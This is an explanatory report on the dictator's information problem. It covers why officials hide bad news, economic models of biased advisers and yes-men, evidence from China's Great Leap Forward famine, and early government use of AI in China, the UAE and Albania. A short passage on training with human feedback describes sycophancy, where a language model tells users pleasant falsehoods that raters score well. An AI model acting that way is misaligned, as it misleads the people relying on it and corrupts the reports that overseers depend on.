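# The dictator's information problem and government by AI

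## What the dictator's information problem is

The dictator's information problem is that rulers with unchecked power struggle to learn the truth about their own countries, because the people who know it are afraid to tell them. A ruler here means one person, or a very small group, whose decisions no institution can overturn. Economists and political scientists have blamed the problem for famines, false statistics and failed wars. Since governments began handing parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), there has been a newer dispute, alongside the historical one, about whether AI would solve the problem or recreate it in another form.

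For example, a ruler announces that this year's crop will be the best in a decade. A district official has walked the fields and knows that a third of his district's crop has failed. If he reports this, he contradicts the ruler in writing, and his superiors may call him incompetent or a saboteur. If he reports a good harvest, he is safe until the granary runs out in spring, and by then he may have another post or somebody else to blame. So he reports a good harvest. The ruler receives forty reports like this one, believes the harvest is good, and exports grain.

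Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research on dictatorship, write that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule. Their examples include the Argentine junta's decision to seize the Falkland Islands and Nicolae Ceausescu's decision to call a mass meeting in Romania in December 1989. Both decisions helped bring down the regimes that made them. "Almost as a rule" is the judgement of two specialists rather than a count, and these examples can't show how often dictators are well informed, because they are cases that ended in disaster.

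### Three conditions

A dictator has an information problem when someone else knows something he needs to know, that person would be worse off telling him than hiding it, and he cannot easily check.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the false harvest report does no harm, or the official never writes it. A ruler who can see the fields from his palace does not depend on the official. If the official expects thanks for an early warning, he has no reason to lie. And if the ruler could ride out and count the sacks in a morning, he would catch the lie, so the official would probably not risk it.

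Fear of missing a promotion is enough to make an official shade a report, even without the threat of prison or death. GZERO Media (2023), writing about Russia, China and Iran, observes that people who want to gain or keep privileges under such governments know that the quickest way is to please their superiors. Whether they report bad news depends on how the penalty for reporting it compares with the consequences of hiding it, including the risk of being caught. Formal models of misreporting spell out this comparison. Employees of large firms face a similar choice, but dictatorships punish more heavily and lack outsiders who gain by publishing the bad news. Democratic governments also lie every day, as GZERO Media concedes, but independent media and opposition parties make the lies easier to expose.

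A dictator's police, inspectors and spies don't solve the problem of checking what he is told, because they are also subordinates with superiors to please. Egorov and Sonin describe the ruler's choice as a dilemma. If he lets a free press collect the facts, his citizens read them too, and learn both how corrupt he is and how many others want him gone. If he relies on secret services and digital surveillance, he has to share power and the profits of office with the people who run the services. Some rulers accept these drawbacks. In earlier work with Sergei Guriev, Egorov and Sonin found that dictatorships with more oil tend to have less media freedom, but found no such effect in democracies. Their explanation is that a poor ruler needs the press to keep his bureaucrats honest, while one with oil money can manage without it.

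The literature uses "dictator's dilemma" in more than one sense. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2023), a study of distorted information flows in autocracies, uses the term for roughly the problem this section describes. The economist Ronald Wintrobe used it for a narrower claim, that repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent from him. Below, "dictator's dilemma" always means Wintrobe's claim, and "information problem" means the three conditions.

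### What it is easily confused with

Four other problems can leave a ruler just as ignorant or lead him to equally bad decisions. None stems from a subordinate's fear, although two are hard to separate from it in practice.

The best-known version of the problem comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no central authority can collect knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as that a certain machine is standing idle or that a warehouse has surplus stock. A shipper who makes his living by using space on half-empty tramp steamers relies on this kind of knowledge. Hayek held that by its nature it "cannot enter into statistics", because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be exactly what the decision depends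 on. His remedy was to leave the decision to the person on the spot, who can learn the little he needs to know about conditions elsewhere from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and its users economise, though hardly any of them need to know why it is scarce.

An example from the harvest story is the farmer who knows that his low field will recover if it rains by Thursday. He would tell anyone who asked, but nobody knows to ask, the form has no column for it, and the news would be out of date by the time it reached the capital. Fear plays no part in this, so making officials safe would not help. A better system for collecting information might help somewhat, because part of Hayek's objection rests on the crudeness of statistics, and a system that took in the farmer's own words would not have to lump his field with the others. It is unclear how much of the objection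 would survive. But such a system would help most with knowledge that people are willing to share, and the dictator's information problem concerns facts that they would rather keep to themselves.

A ruler may also hold true reports that nobody has had time to read. Public tendering in the Chinese city of Hefei is an example. According to People's Daily's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province*, an AI system there analysed a tender for lifts in 15 minutes, where five experts would typically need three and a half hours. Since the start of 2025 it has gone through about 36,000 tender documents and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses. Much of what it found was overload: the clauses were on paper, and reading them all took more hours than the experts had. Fear does not explain that, and speed is a real cure for it. The same system compares rival bids for signs of collusion,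 and in one sewer project it turned up 44 typing errors that two supposedly independent bidders had in common. There somebody was hiding something, for profit and not from fear, and the software helped by making a check cheap. (The figures are the local authorities' own.)

An official can also mislead the ruler through honest error. He may inspect the fields in June and correctly report a good crop, which blight then destroys in July. His own fear plays no part in that mistake, but the ruler's fear may explain why he was appointed. In a model that Egorov and Sonin describe, a ruler chooses between competent and incompetent ministers. The competent minister is better at recognising a real threat, but also more likely to side with the ruler's enemies when the ruler is weak. An insecure ruler therefore prefers the incompetent minister, whose reports may be sincere but worthless. Promising that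 minister safety would not improve his reports.

Last, the ruler may hear the truth and reject it. The official writes that a third of the crop has failed, but the ruler decides that the man just wants a lower quota and exports the grain anyway. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a theoretical paper on how repression and bad decisions feed each other, traces policy disasters to the combination of a leader's miscalculation and institutions that give better-informed subordinates no chance to stop him. Accurate reports would not change those institutions. Fear cannot explain the ruler's refusal to believe the report, since the official did speak, but the refusal may well lead to fear. If the ruler dismisses him, the other thirty-nine officials learn that telling the truth can get them dismissed, and next year the ruler will be ignorant because they are afraid to report, which is the information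 problem proper. A historian who knows only that the grain left the country cannot tell whether the ruler never heard the truth or heard it and rejected it, and the same is true of most of the famous cases.

### Language models, agents and proxy metrics

Most of the AI systems that governments now adopt are built around a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. The resulting model is good at continuing text but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions.

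Developers therefore usually add a further stage, training on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Because they cannot mark millions of answers by hand, developers train another model on the marks to predict which answer a human rater would choose. They then adjust the language model to produce more of the answers that this second model scores highly. The procedure rewards accuracy if raters prefer accurate answers, as they may when they check the facts, but if they cannot or do not check, a pleasant falsehood can score as well as the truth or better. This is one suspected origin of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

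The raters' preference is a proxy metric, a measured quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Governments used proxy metrics long before computers. A ruler who wants his people fed may count the grain that each district delivers to the state granary, because deliveries are easier to measure than hunger. An official can then meet his target by sending in the grain saved for planting. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

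An AI agent is a language model with the means to act. Xinhua's *에이전트 도입 가속화…산업 현장에 진출하는 ‘디지털 직원’* (2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who describes an agent as a loop of four parts: the model, a memory, the ability to call on software tools, and the ability to plan. A plain language model can tell someone how to renew a trade licence, while an agent with the right permissions can look up the lease, take the payment and issue the licence. In this report, "AI administrator" means an AI system that does an official's work in this way, whether it gathers reports, advises, decides cases or carries out orders.

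### Three degrees of government by AI

"A state run by AI" can mean quite different arrangements, and they differ in how many people are left who might be afraid.

At the first degree, human officials use AI tools and remain responsible for the result. In Hefei, a human panel examined the system's findings on the lift tender before approving them. People's Daily reports a unanimous adoption rate of 91 per cent in 657 cases that experts reviewed later, which could mean that the system is very good or that the reviewers have stopped looking hard. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first used an AI platform in September 2026 to analyse proposals before its meetings and prepare summaries. Software now processes officials' papers before the people who govern them read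 them. But human beings still write those papers, with the same reasons for caution as before, so if forty harvest reports are false, an accurate summary will repeat their false claims.

At the second degree, AI administrators handle the cases and human supervisors watch over them. Some governments have begun to do this. WAM reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences before the holder asks, and that the emirate of Ajman completed a trade licence renewal through an AI agent in July 2026. In one district of Wuhan, according to Xinhua, an agent sorts residents' complaints, drafts replies and sends out work orders. The Wuhan system is the most relevant to the dictator's information problem because complaints carry information upward, whereas licence renewals are routine and give nobody bad news to hide.

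At the third degree, which no existing state has reached, a ruler governs with almost no human staff. AI administrators gather the facts, advise him, decide cases and carry out his orders, with no officials between him and them.

The UAE's official claims about AI go well beyond what its first government agents appear to do. In April 2026, the cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, declared that "AI is no longer a tool", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The government launched its first four agents a month later. As Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes them, they are largely tools. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, and the "customer happiness"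 agent finds information for service staff.

Albania, which is a democracy, went further in name. In September 2025 its parliament confirmed a government that included Diella, a software avatar, as minister of state for AI, with a role in public procurement. A year later the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been written, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating officials at the agency that built and runs Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella in the scheme. But although the software had no ambitions of its own, as was noted in its inaugural speech, the people who managed it may have had them.

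Present systems, then, belong to the first degree and the beginnings of the second. The evidence for even this comes largely from state news agencies and government offices reporting on their own success, and in the UAE and China the information problem gives reason to doubt such reports. Claims about the third degree are arguments extrapolated from how present models behave and how past dictatorships worked, and no one has observed a system of that degree.

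The extrapolations point in opposite directions. Governing without officials seems to remove the liar from the harvest story, since there is no district official to frighten, but the farmers remain, as do the engineers who maintain the system and whoever chose what it should measure. *Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous, contrary to the common assumption that a state with more data and fewer scruples must have the advantage. The question is whether a ruler whose state ran on AI systems and mass data would learn the truth about his country, or whether flattering model outputs, data from frightened people and gamed measures would hide it from him as his officials did.

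## Why officials hide bad news from a ruler

The official with the bad harvest has to weigh the penalty for reporting it against the penalty for a lie that the ruler discovers. The simplest account of his choice multiplies each penalty by the chance of suffering it and compares the results. He lies when

*p × B > q × L*

where *p* is the chance that the ruler punishes bad news and *B* is what that punishment costs the official, while *q* is the chance that the ruler catches a lie and *L* is what the liar then loses.

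### The balance of penalties

Suppose that a ruler punishes bad news half the time, and that the punishment, such as a lost post or a year in prison, does the official 10 units of harm. Telling the truth then brings him 5 units of harm on average. If the ruler catches one lie in ten and a caught liar suffers 30 units, lying brings an average of 3. The official therefore lies, even though the penalty for lying is three times as heavy as the penalty for bad news. If the ruler's inspectors caught more than one lie in six, lying would bring more than 5 units on average, and the official would tell the truth.

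Now suppose the ruler becomes more brutal and multiplies both penalties by ten. The official expects a penalty of 50 for telling the truth and 30 for lying, so he still lies. With the better inspectors, the figures are 50 and 60, and he still tells the truth. His choice depends on which penalty is larger, so general terror, which raises both, can't be what makes him lie. A cruel ruler who audits his granaries may therefore be better informed than a mild one who hears only good news because he never checks anything and denies promotion to officials who bring bad news.

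Terror does matter in one respect, because punishments have a maximum. Suppose the ruler tries to multiply both penalties by five for the official who tells the truth because the inspectors are good, but the harshest penalty he can impose is 50. The penalty for bad news rises from 10 to 50, while the penalty for lying rises from 30 to 50 instead of 150. The official now loses 25 by telling the truth and 10 by lying, so he lies. A ruler who already shoots people for bad reports cannot punish them more severely for false ones.

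The chance of getting caught also depends on what other officials do. If every other district has reported a good harvest, a false report of a good harvest will attract less attention than an honest report of a bad one. Lying can therefore spread even if the penalties stay the same, and a ruler who inherits dishonest officials may need much better inspectors than a ruler who inherits honest ones.

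The inequality leaves out a lot. Some officials will tell the truth even if they suffer for it, because they can't bear to see people starve. Others expect a medal for a record harvest, which encourages lying just as punishment for failure does. Timing also matters, because the penalty for a lie comes later, if at all. But each of these factors can be added to the inequality as another advantage or disadvantage of lying.

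### Small lies in a long hierarchy

A harvest figure usually passes through several officials before it reaches the ruler, and each can inflate it. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and five officials, from the village head up to the minister, each add 10 per cent to the figure they receive. The village head reports 110 tonnes, the next official reports 121, and the minister eventually tells the ruler 161. Each increase could pass for optimism, but together they lead the ruler to believe the harvest was 61 tonnes larger than it was.

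The ruler can't work out the true harvest because he doesn't know how much each layer of officials adds. If he knew that every layer added exactly 10 per cent, he could divide the reported figure by 1.61 to recover the real one. But if each official might be adding anything from 5 to 15 per cent, a report of 161 tonnes could mean a real harvest of anywhere from 80 to 126 tonnes. A village that needs 100 tonnes to eat could therefore have a surplus or go hungry.

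Warnings that contain no figures can also be lost on the way up. If each of five officials in a chain passes on a warning 80 per cent of the time, about a third of warnings reach the ruler. An official who drops a warning or rounds up a figure runs less risk than one who invents a harvest, because he can blame whoever reported to him.

Real officials don't add a constant percentage, and many would report whatever figure the plan required. The arithmetic only shows that a ruler can be badly wrong about his country when no official below him tells a large lie, and that a shorter chain would help even if the people in it were no more honest. With two layers instead of five, the 100 tonnes would have been reported as 121.

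### Conformity without fear

Subordinates may also tell a superior what he already thinks even when he has no wish to punish bad news. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, traces this conformity to a common problem in how workers are paid. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the paper's mechanism in plain terms.

A superior wants to know some number, such as the size of the harvest. He has a rough guess, and he employs a subordinate to find a more exact figure. Because careful work takes effort, he would like to pay more for an accurate report. But nobody will ever learn the true figure, so he can only pay more the closer the report is to his own guess.

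This works as long as the subordinate doesn't know his superior's guess. The guess bears some relation to the truth, so the subordinate's best way to get close to it is to measure the fields. But once he can find out what his superior thinks, he does better by studying his superior instead. If the guess is 100 and the subordinate's measurements suggest 70, an honest report of 70 looks the same as careless work, and he loses money for making it.

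Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. A flat salary gives employees less reason to work hard, but also less reason to distort their reports. He also expected firms with this problem to centralise decisions more than they otherwise would. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, found a related problem with supervisors who reward their favourites. A firm could monitor the supervisors' decisions directly, but this risks creating yes-men. The firm may prefer to make pay less sensitive to performance and to allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, even though it knows the rules are inefficient.

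Conformity of this kind pulls reports toward the superior's opinion. A frightened official makes the harvest look better than it was, whereas Prendergast's yes-man would make it look worse if his superior were a pessimist. He would also report plots to a ruler who suspected them everywhere. In principle, this difference makes it possible to tell fear from conformity, but both predict the same false reports when a ruler believes that his own policies are working.

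Overcoming Bias reasonably objects that a superior in Prendergast's position ought to hide his opinion until the last possible moment, since it is useless as a check once his subordinates know it. Yet real superiors with yes-men around them usually make their opinions plain. Overcoming Bias suggests that they do so to display dominance, or because their own superiors will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. Only the first explanation carries over easily to a ruler, who has no superior. Prendergast's model explains why officials would copy the ruler who announced the best crop in a decade before any reports came in, but not why he revealed his opinion so early.

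### What a biased adviser can convey

Advisers also shade their reports because their aims differ from the ruler's. A district official may want the ruler to think the harvest was slightly better than it was, because successful districts get new roads. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can convey when he has private information and his listener knows he is biased. In the basic case, which economists call cheap talk, lying carries no direct penalty and the listener cannot check what the adviser says.

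Suppose the harvest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The ruler wants to know the exact figure, the official always wants him to believe it is 10 higher than it is, and both know this. If the ruler believed exact figures, the official would add 10. The ruler would learn to subtract 10, so the official would add 20, and before long the ruler could learn nothing from an exact figure.

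Crawford and Sobel proved that the ruler can believe only a coarse message in this situation. In this example, the official in effect reports whether the harvest is below or above 30. The ruler assumes the middle of the range, which is 15 if the official says "poor" and 65 if he says "good". An official whose harvest is exactly 30 would like the ruler to believe 40, which is 25 away from both, so he has no reason to prefer either word. Officials with smaller harvests do better by saying "poor", and officials with larger harvests do better by saying "good". Nobody gains by lying, but the ruler can't tell a harvest of 35 from one of 95.

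The larger the bias, the fewer bands the official can convey. If he wanted the ruler to believe a figure only 1 too high, he could convey up to seven bands. With a bias of 25 or more, he could convey no information.

All of this can happen without fear. A ministry that wants a larger budget has the same difficulty with a finance minister in a democracy. But fear can make the difficulty worse by widening the gap between the truth and what the official wants the ruler to believe.

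The ruler in this model ends up uninformed but not deceived, because he knows his officials are biased and discounts what they say accordingly. The ruler who exports grain he doesn't have has also underestimated how much his officials shade their reports. The five-layer hierarchy shows how easily that could happen.

Cheap talk is also an extreme case, since real liars, including the official with the bad harvest, run some risk. At the opposite extreme, economists study advisers who can withhold a fact but can't lie about it, so the listener can draw conclusions from their silence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where an adviser can lie but faces some drawback for doing so.

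### Why a ruler may prefer a worse adviser

An insecure ruler may also prefer incompetent advisers. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Egorov and Sonin, traces this preference to the danger of treason by a close associate. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls their model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) explains the same preference by the subordinate's prospects elsewhere, since someone with few prospects under another ruler has more reason to keep this one in power.

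Egorov and Sonin's later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, works through the adviser's decision in detail. A ruler faces a rival and doesn't know whether he is vulnerable. He can take a safe course, which is expensive but protects him, or a risky one, which costs nothing but loses him power if he is vulnerable. His adviser receives a signal about which situation they are in. If the signal shows danger, the adviser can report it and collect his wage, or he can tell the ruler that all is well and hope for a reward from the rival. Should the ruler survive anyway, he punishes the betrayal. The smallest reward that would tempt the adviser is

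*R = w + (w + F) × (1 − v)(1 − c) / (v × c)*

where *w* is his wage, *F* is the punishment for betrayal, *v* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and *c* is the adviser's competence. Competence here means the chance that his signal is right, from one half for a man who might as well toss a coin to 1 for a man who is never wrong.

An invented example shows how strongly an adviser's competence affects his willingness to betray the ruler. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, the adviser's wage is 1 and the punishment for a failed betrayal is 9. A mediocre adviser, who knows he is right 60 per cent of the time, sees signs of danger. He puts the chance that the danger is real at 27 per cent, and would need a reward of about 28 to risk betrayal. An able adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time and sees the same signs puts the chance at 69 per cent and would need about 5.4.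 An adviser who was never wrong would betray the ruler for any reward above his wage.

The ruler must weigh this against the value of good advice, which saves him from paying for precautions he doesn't need. Egorov and Sonin prove that he will choose a less competent adviser when he has more to lose by falling from power, and a more competent one when precautions are more expensive.

Repression then makes the problem worse. Executing a defeated rival may give the ruler a period without challenges, since a new rival may take time to appear, but it also gives him a record of executing rivals. In the equilibria that Egorov and Sonin study, a ruler with such a record always executes the next loser. A challenger who defeats him will execute him, even if that challenger has never executed anybody, as long as the risk of natural death is small. Because the ruler now risks losing his life as well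 as his office, he chooses an even less competent adviser and is more likely to make a disastrous decision. Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy and offer it as an explanation for the invasion of Ukraine.

Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, a summary of the theory for general readers, describes an autocrat who ends up with only sycophants to guide him. This is a little misleading. The main fear in the model is the ruler's own. The mediocre adviser is mostly loyal but doesn't know much. The adviser who lies does so because he hopes to profit from the ruler's fall, even though the ruler would have rewarded him for the bad news.

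The theory also depends on the ruler having no better way to protect himself. Egorov and Sonin cite a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general available and keeps him short of money. They also discuss Francisco Franco, who brought capable technocrats into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, long after taking power. They argue that repression had fallen sharply by then, which fits the theory but also means that the slide into degeneracy can be reversed.

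These models don't support precise predictions. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the viziers paper's two authors called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but often impractical for forecasts. Egorov and Sonin write in their survey that a game between a dictator and one subordinate represents a dictatorship about as well as a game between a principal and an agent represents a large firm.

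### How the distortion grows

The models so far explain why a report is false, but they don't show how the falsehood in a ruler's picture of his country builds up over the years. The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze tried to describe this in *The Dictator’s Dilemma*. He treats the country as a machine that the ruler steers by reading a faulty gauge. Two equations govern it:

*dv = α(e − v) dt + σ dW*

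*de = −k g(e, v) dt*

In these equations, *v* is the distance between the country and the ruler's plan, and it is negative when the country falls short. The advisers hide part of the shortfall, *e*, so the ruler sees and corrects only *v − e*. The constant *α* measures how quickly his orders take effect, and *σ dW* stands for random trouble such as bad weather and strikes. In the second equation, which describes the advisers, the function *g* is never negative, so they never take back a lie. It grows with the country's difficulties until the lies are so large that the advisers have to be careful. The constant *k* sets how fast the lies grow.

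A small example shows how the ratchet works. Output falls 10 units below plan, and the advisers admit to 8. The ruler adds workers until the reports show output back on target, but real output is still 2 below. Then a drought takes away another 6. The real gap is now 8, but the advisers report only 5, hiding 3 where they had hidden 2 before. The ruler corrects for 5 and believes the problem is solved, while output remains 3 below plan. The advisers cannot admit to the missing 3, because the reports would suddenly worsen for no visible reason and the ruler would want to know why.

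In Putkaradze's simulations, a new ruler with honest advisers does well at first, and the gap between the country's state and his plan shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in the first year. After ten to twenty months the gap starts to grow again, and by month 150, when the simulation ends, it is several times as large as when he took power. The ruler thinks throughout that his government is doing reasonably well, because the gap he can see stays small. Making his control ten times as strong only halves the later deviations. Consulting ten advisers doesn't solve the problem either, because they all drift in the same direction and so does their average.

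The result depends heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink. When Putkaradze let advisers quietly withdraw a lie while the problem was still small, the simulated country usually settled close to its plan, although a run of shocks could still push it away from the plan. He therefore recommends that a ruler let advisers correct themselves without punishment, leave decisions to people who know the real state of affairs, and listen to a range of opinions without pressing for agreement. He says a ruler who can't do these things should leave office after about as long as a democratic leader would.

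That last recommendation is weaker than it looks, because Putkaradze assumed the pace at which advisers become dishonest rather than measuring it. He had errors grow a hundredfold in eight years because democracies tend to change their leaders after eight to ten. This assumption partly explains why the simulated dictatorship loses its early advantage by the time a democracy would have held its elections.

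He also compared the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, measuring the gap as the difference between official figures and low Western estimates. The model's curve fits the data fairly well, but he kept the assumed pace and fitted other parameters to the same short series. A widening gap is also consistent with many other explanations, so the match is weak evidence for this one.

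### What a promise of safety would change

These models depend on dictatorship to different degrees. The reporting inequality requires a penalty for bad news, but the person imposing it need not be a dictator. Prendergast's yes-men and Crawford and Sobel's biased advisers require no such penalty and are found in firms and democracies as well. The loyalty-competence trade-off requires a superior who fears his subordinates, and it is strongest where losing office may mean losing one's life. A chief executive or prime minister usually has less to fear from removal and can appoint more competent people. Putkaradze's advisers are frightened and can never admit an earlier lie. Some company managers are in the same position, but a company's owners can replace the person at the top.

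If a ruler promised never again to punish anyone for bad news, and his officials believed him, the official with the bad harvest would tell the truth, as long as good harvests weren't rewarded. Putkaradze's advisers could also take back their earlier lies. But a subordinate whose pay depended on agreeing with the ruler would still agree with him, and a biased adviser would still slant his reports.

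The officials would also have to believe the ruler's promise not to punish bad news. Egorov and Sonin suggest that democracies attract more talented people into government partly because a dictator can't commit to sparing the lives of those who plot against him and fail. A promise not to punish bad news has the same problem, because no institution can hold the ruler to it.

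## What famines, statistics and wars show

Historians can often prove that officials lied to a dictator, but it is much harder to prove that the lie caused the disaster that followed. It did so only if somebody below the ruler knew the facts, the ruler believed the false version, and he would have been willing to act differently if he had heard the truth. Archives can help with the first two conditions, but the third is harder to establish because it concerns a decision the ruler never had to make.

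### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and merge its farms into large communes. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed between 16 and 30 million people. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) traces much of the damage to false harvest reports.

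In early 1958, before the harvest, Mao attacked senior colleagues who wanted slower growth, including Zhou Enlai, and forced them to confess that their caution had been a mistake. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, lost his post over similar doubts, while Mao's supporters won promotion. Local officials then began to compete for record yields. In June a commune in Henan claimed about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare, and by September one claim from Guangdong was for about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare.

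All 22 provinces for which Fan and his co-authors have figures overstated their harvests in 1958. Jilin overstated its harvest the least, by 13 per cent. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes when it had grown about 12 million. Together the 22 provinces claimed about 417 million tonnes, and later recalculation put their real output at about 186 million.

The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was exaggeration and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that after allowing for inflated reports the national harvest would be 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Like the ruler at the top of the five-layer hierarchy, Tan couldn't tell how much to subtract.

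The government then acted as if it had a surplus. Mao proposed planting less grain to rest the soil, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was 15 per cent smaller than the previous one, yet the state took at least a tenth more grain from the countryside. It exported a net 4.2 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1960, when about 10 million people died, the state still exported a net 2.7 million tonnes and held 16.5 million tonnes in its granaries.

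Some people lower down had better figures. Xue Muqiao, who directed the National Bureau of Statistics, recalled in his memoirs that he advised statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues inferred what officials knew about the famine in 1959 from what they did with grain, because no document records what each of them knew. From 1958 the central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to hungry villages. If both knew about the famine and wanted to relieve it, the worst-hit provinces should have sent less grain away and sold more back.

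After severe floods in 1954, the central government took about 28 tonnes less grain from a province for every 100 tonnes by which its harvest fell short of the usual level. It made no such reduction in 1959 or 1960, and in 1959 it took more from provinces with higher death rates. It reduced transfers again only in 1961, by about 12 tonnes per 100. Provincial officials reacted much sooner, selling about 15 tonnes back to the villages for every 100 tonnes of lost harvest in 1959 and about 11 in 1960. Some of this grain came from state granaries, and officials often released it without telling Beijing.

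This is good evidence that the provinces knew, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because a central government that knew about the deaths but put exports and feeding the cities first could have produced the same pattern.

Fan and his co-authors give several reasons for doubting that Mao would have accepted the deaths. Peasants were his party's base, and he knew that famines had helped to bring down earlier dynasties. Because of the famine, he also lost much of his authority at a party conference in 1962. Once he acknowledged the famine, he reversed most of his policies. His behaviour in late 1960 suggests that he didn't trust what he had been hearing. In October he heard of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died by April. He asked colleagues to tour the country, and his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they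 saw.

But some of the truth had reached Beijing earlier. In April 1959 Mao himself sent provincial leaders a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food. According to Fan and his co-authors, Beijing received a few such reports that year, told local officials to find solutions, and heard some months later that the problem was under control. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote to Mao in 1959 criticising the Leap and the false yield figures. His letter did not mention famine, but Mao purged him anyway, which made further warnings less likely, and officials went on hiding the deaths.

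Historians disagree about how much more Mao knew. Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) quotes him telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut and other critics reply that he was talking about cancelling half of the planned industrial projects so that the rest could be finished. Zhou's *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) uses state archives to argue that the Leap's failure was "quickly evident and purposefully ignored". This is an example of the information problem if county and provincial secretaries ignored the failure, but if Mao himself ignored it, better reports would not have helped.

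### Careers and rigid quotas

Two other explanations of the famine give less weight to false reports. One is that officials took too much grain because they wanted promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from pleasing Mao. They reported that alternates took about 3 per cent more in excess grain, and associated this with roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people.

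These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In a notice, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (American Political Science Review, 2023), the journal's editors warned that the article may contain errors, including wrongly compiled indicators, that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had tested the idea again by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and again attributed a difference in procurement to rank. That design is better because officials close to the line should be alike in most other ways, but Kung also co-wrote the original article.

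Ambitious officials could have starved peasants even if they had reported every harvest honestly, by seizing too much grain. But Beijing would then have seen that their deliveries left the villages too little to eat. The officials needed false reports to make it look as if the villages could spare the grain, so the two explanations are quite compatible.

The other rival explanation is that the rules for collecting grain could not adjust to a bad year. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, start from two surprising facts. Food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, and regions that produced more food per head had higher death rates.

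An invented example shows how fixed quotas could do this. Suppose each person needs 100 units of grain. The state expects a rich region to grow 200 units per person and sets its quota at 100. It expects a poor region to grow 120 and sets the quota at 20. The harvest then falls by a fifth everywhere. The rich region grows 160, hands over 100 and keeps 60. The poor region grows 96, hands over 20 and keeps 76. Both regions go hungry, the rich one more so, even though no official has lied and the total harvest could feed everyone.

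Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not rigid in other years. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the government cut grain procurement in Hubei from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent the province 450,000 tonnes. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell tended to hand over less. This is a good objection, but it doesn't entirely rule out the quotas as a cause. The 1954 flood was impossible to hide, and the undamaged provinces could make up the difference. In 1959 output fell across the country, and a planner might not have known where to find the missing grain even with honest reports.

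The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Meng, Qian and Yared attribute the rigidity to a government that could not easily collect new information and respond to it, which is partly an information problem. Their explanation doesn't require fear, since slow paperwork in a planned economy would be enough.

The evidence that frightened or ambitious officials misled Beijing about the 1958 harvest is very strong, and the cut in sowing is hard to explain any other way. False reports probably also delayed relief, given that deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961 once the government imported grain and reduced its demands on the countryside. How much of the delay they caused depends on what Mao would have done in 1959 if he had known the truth, which cannot be determined from regressions on grain shipments.

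### Stalin's famine and Sen's thesis

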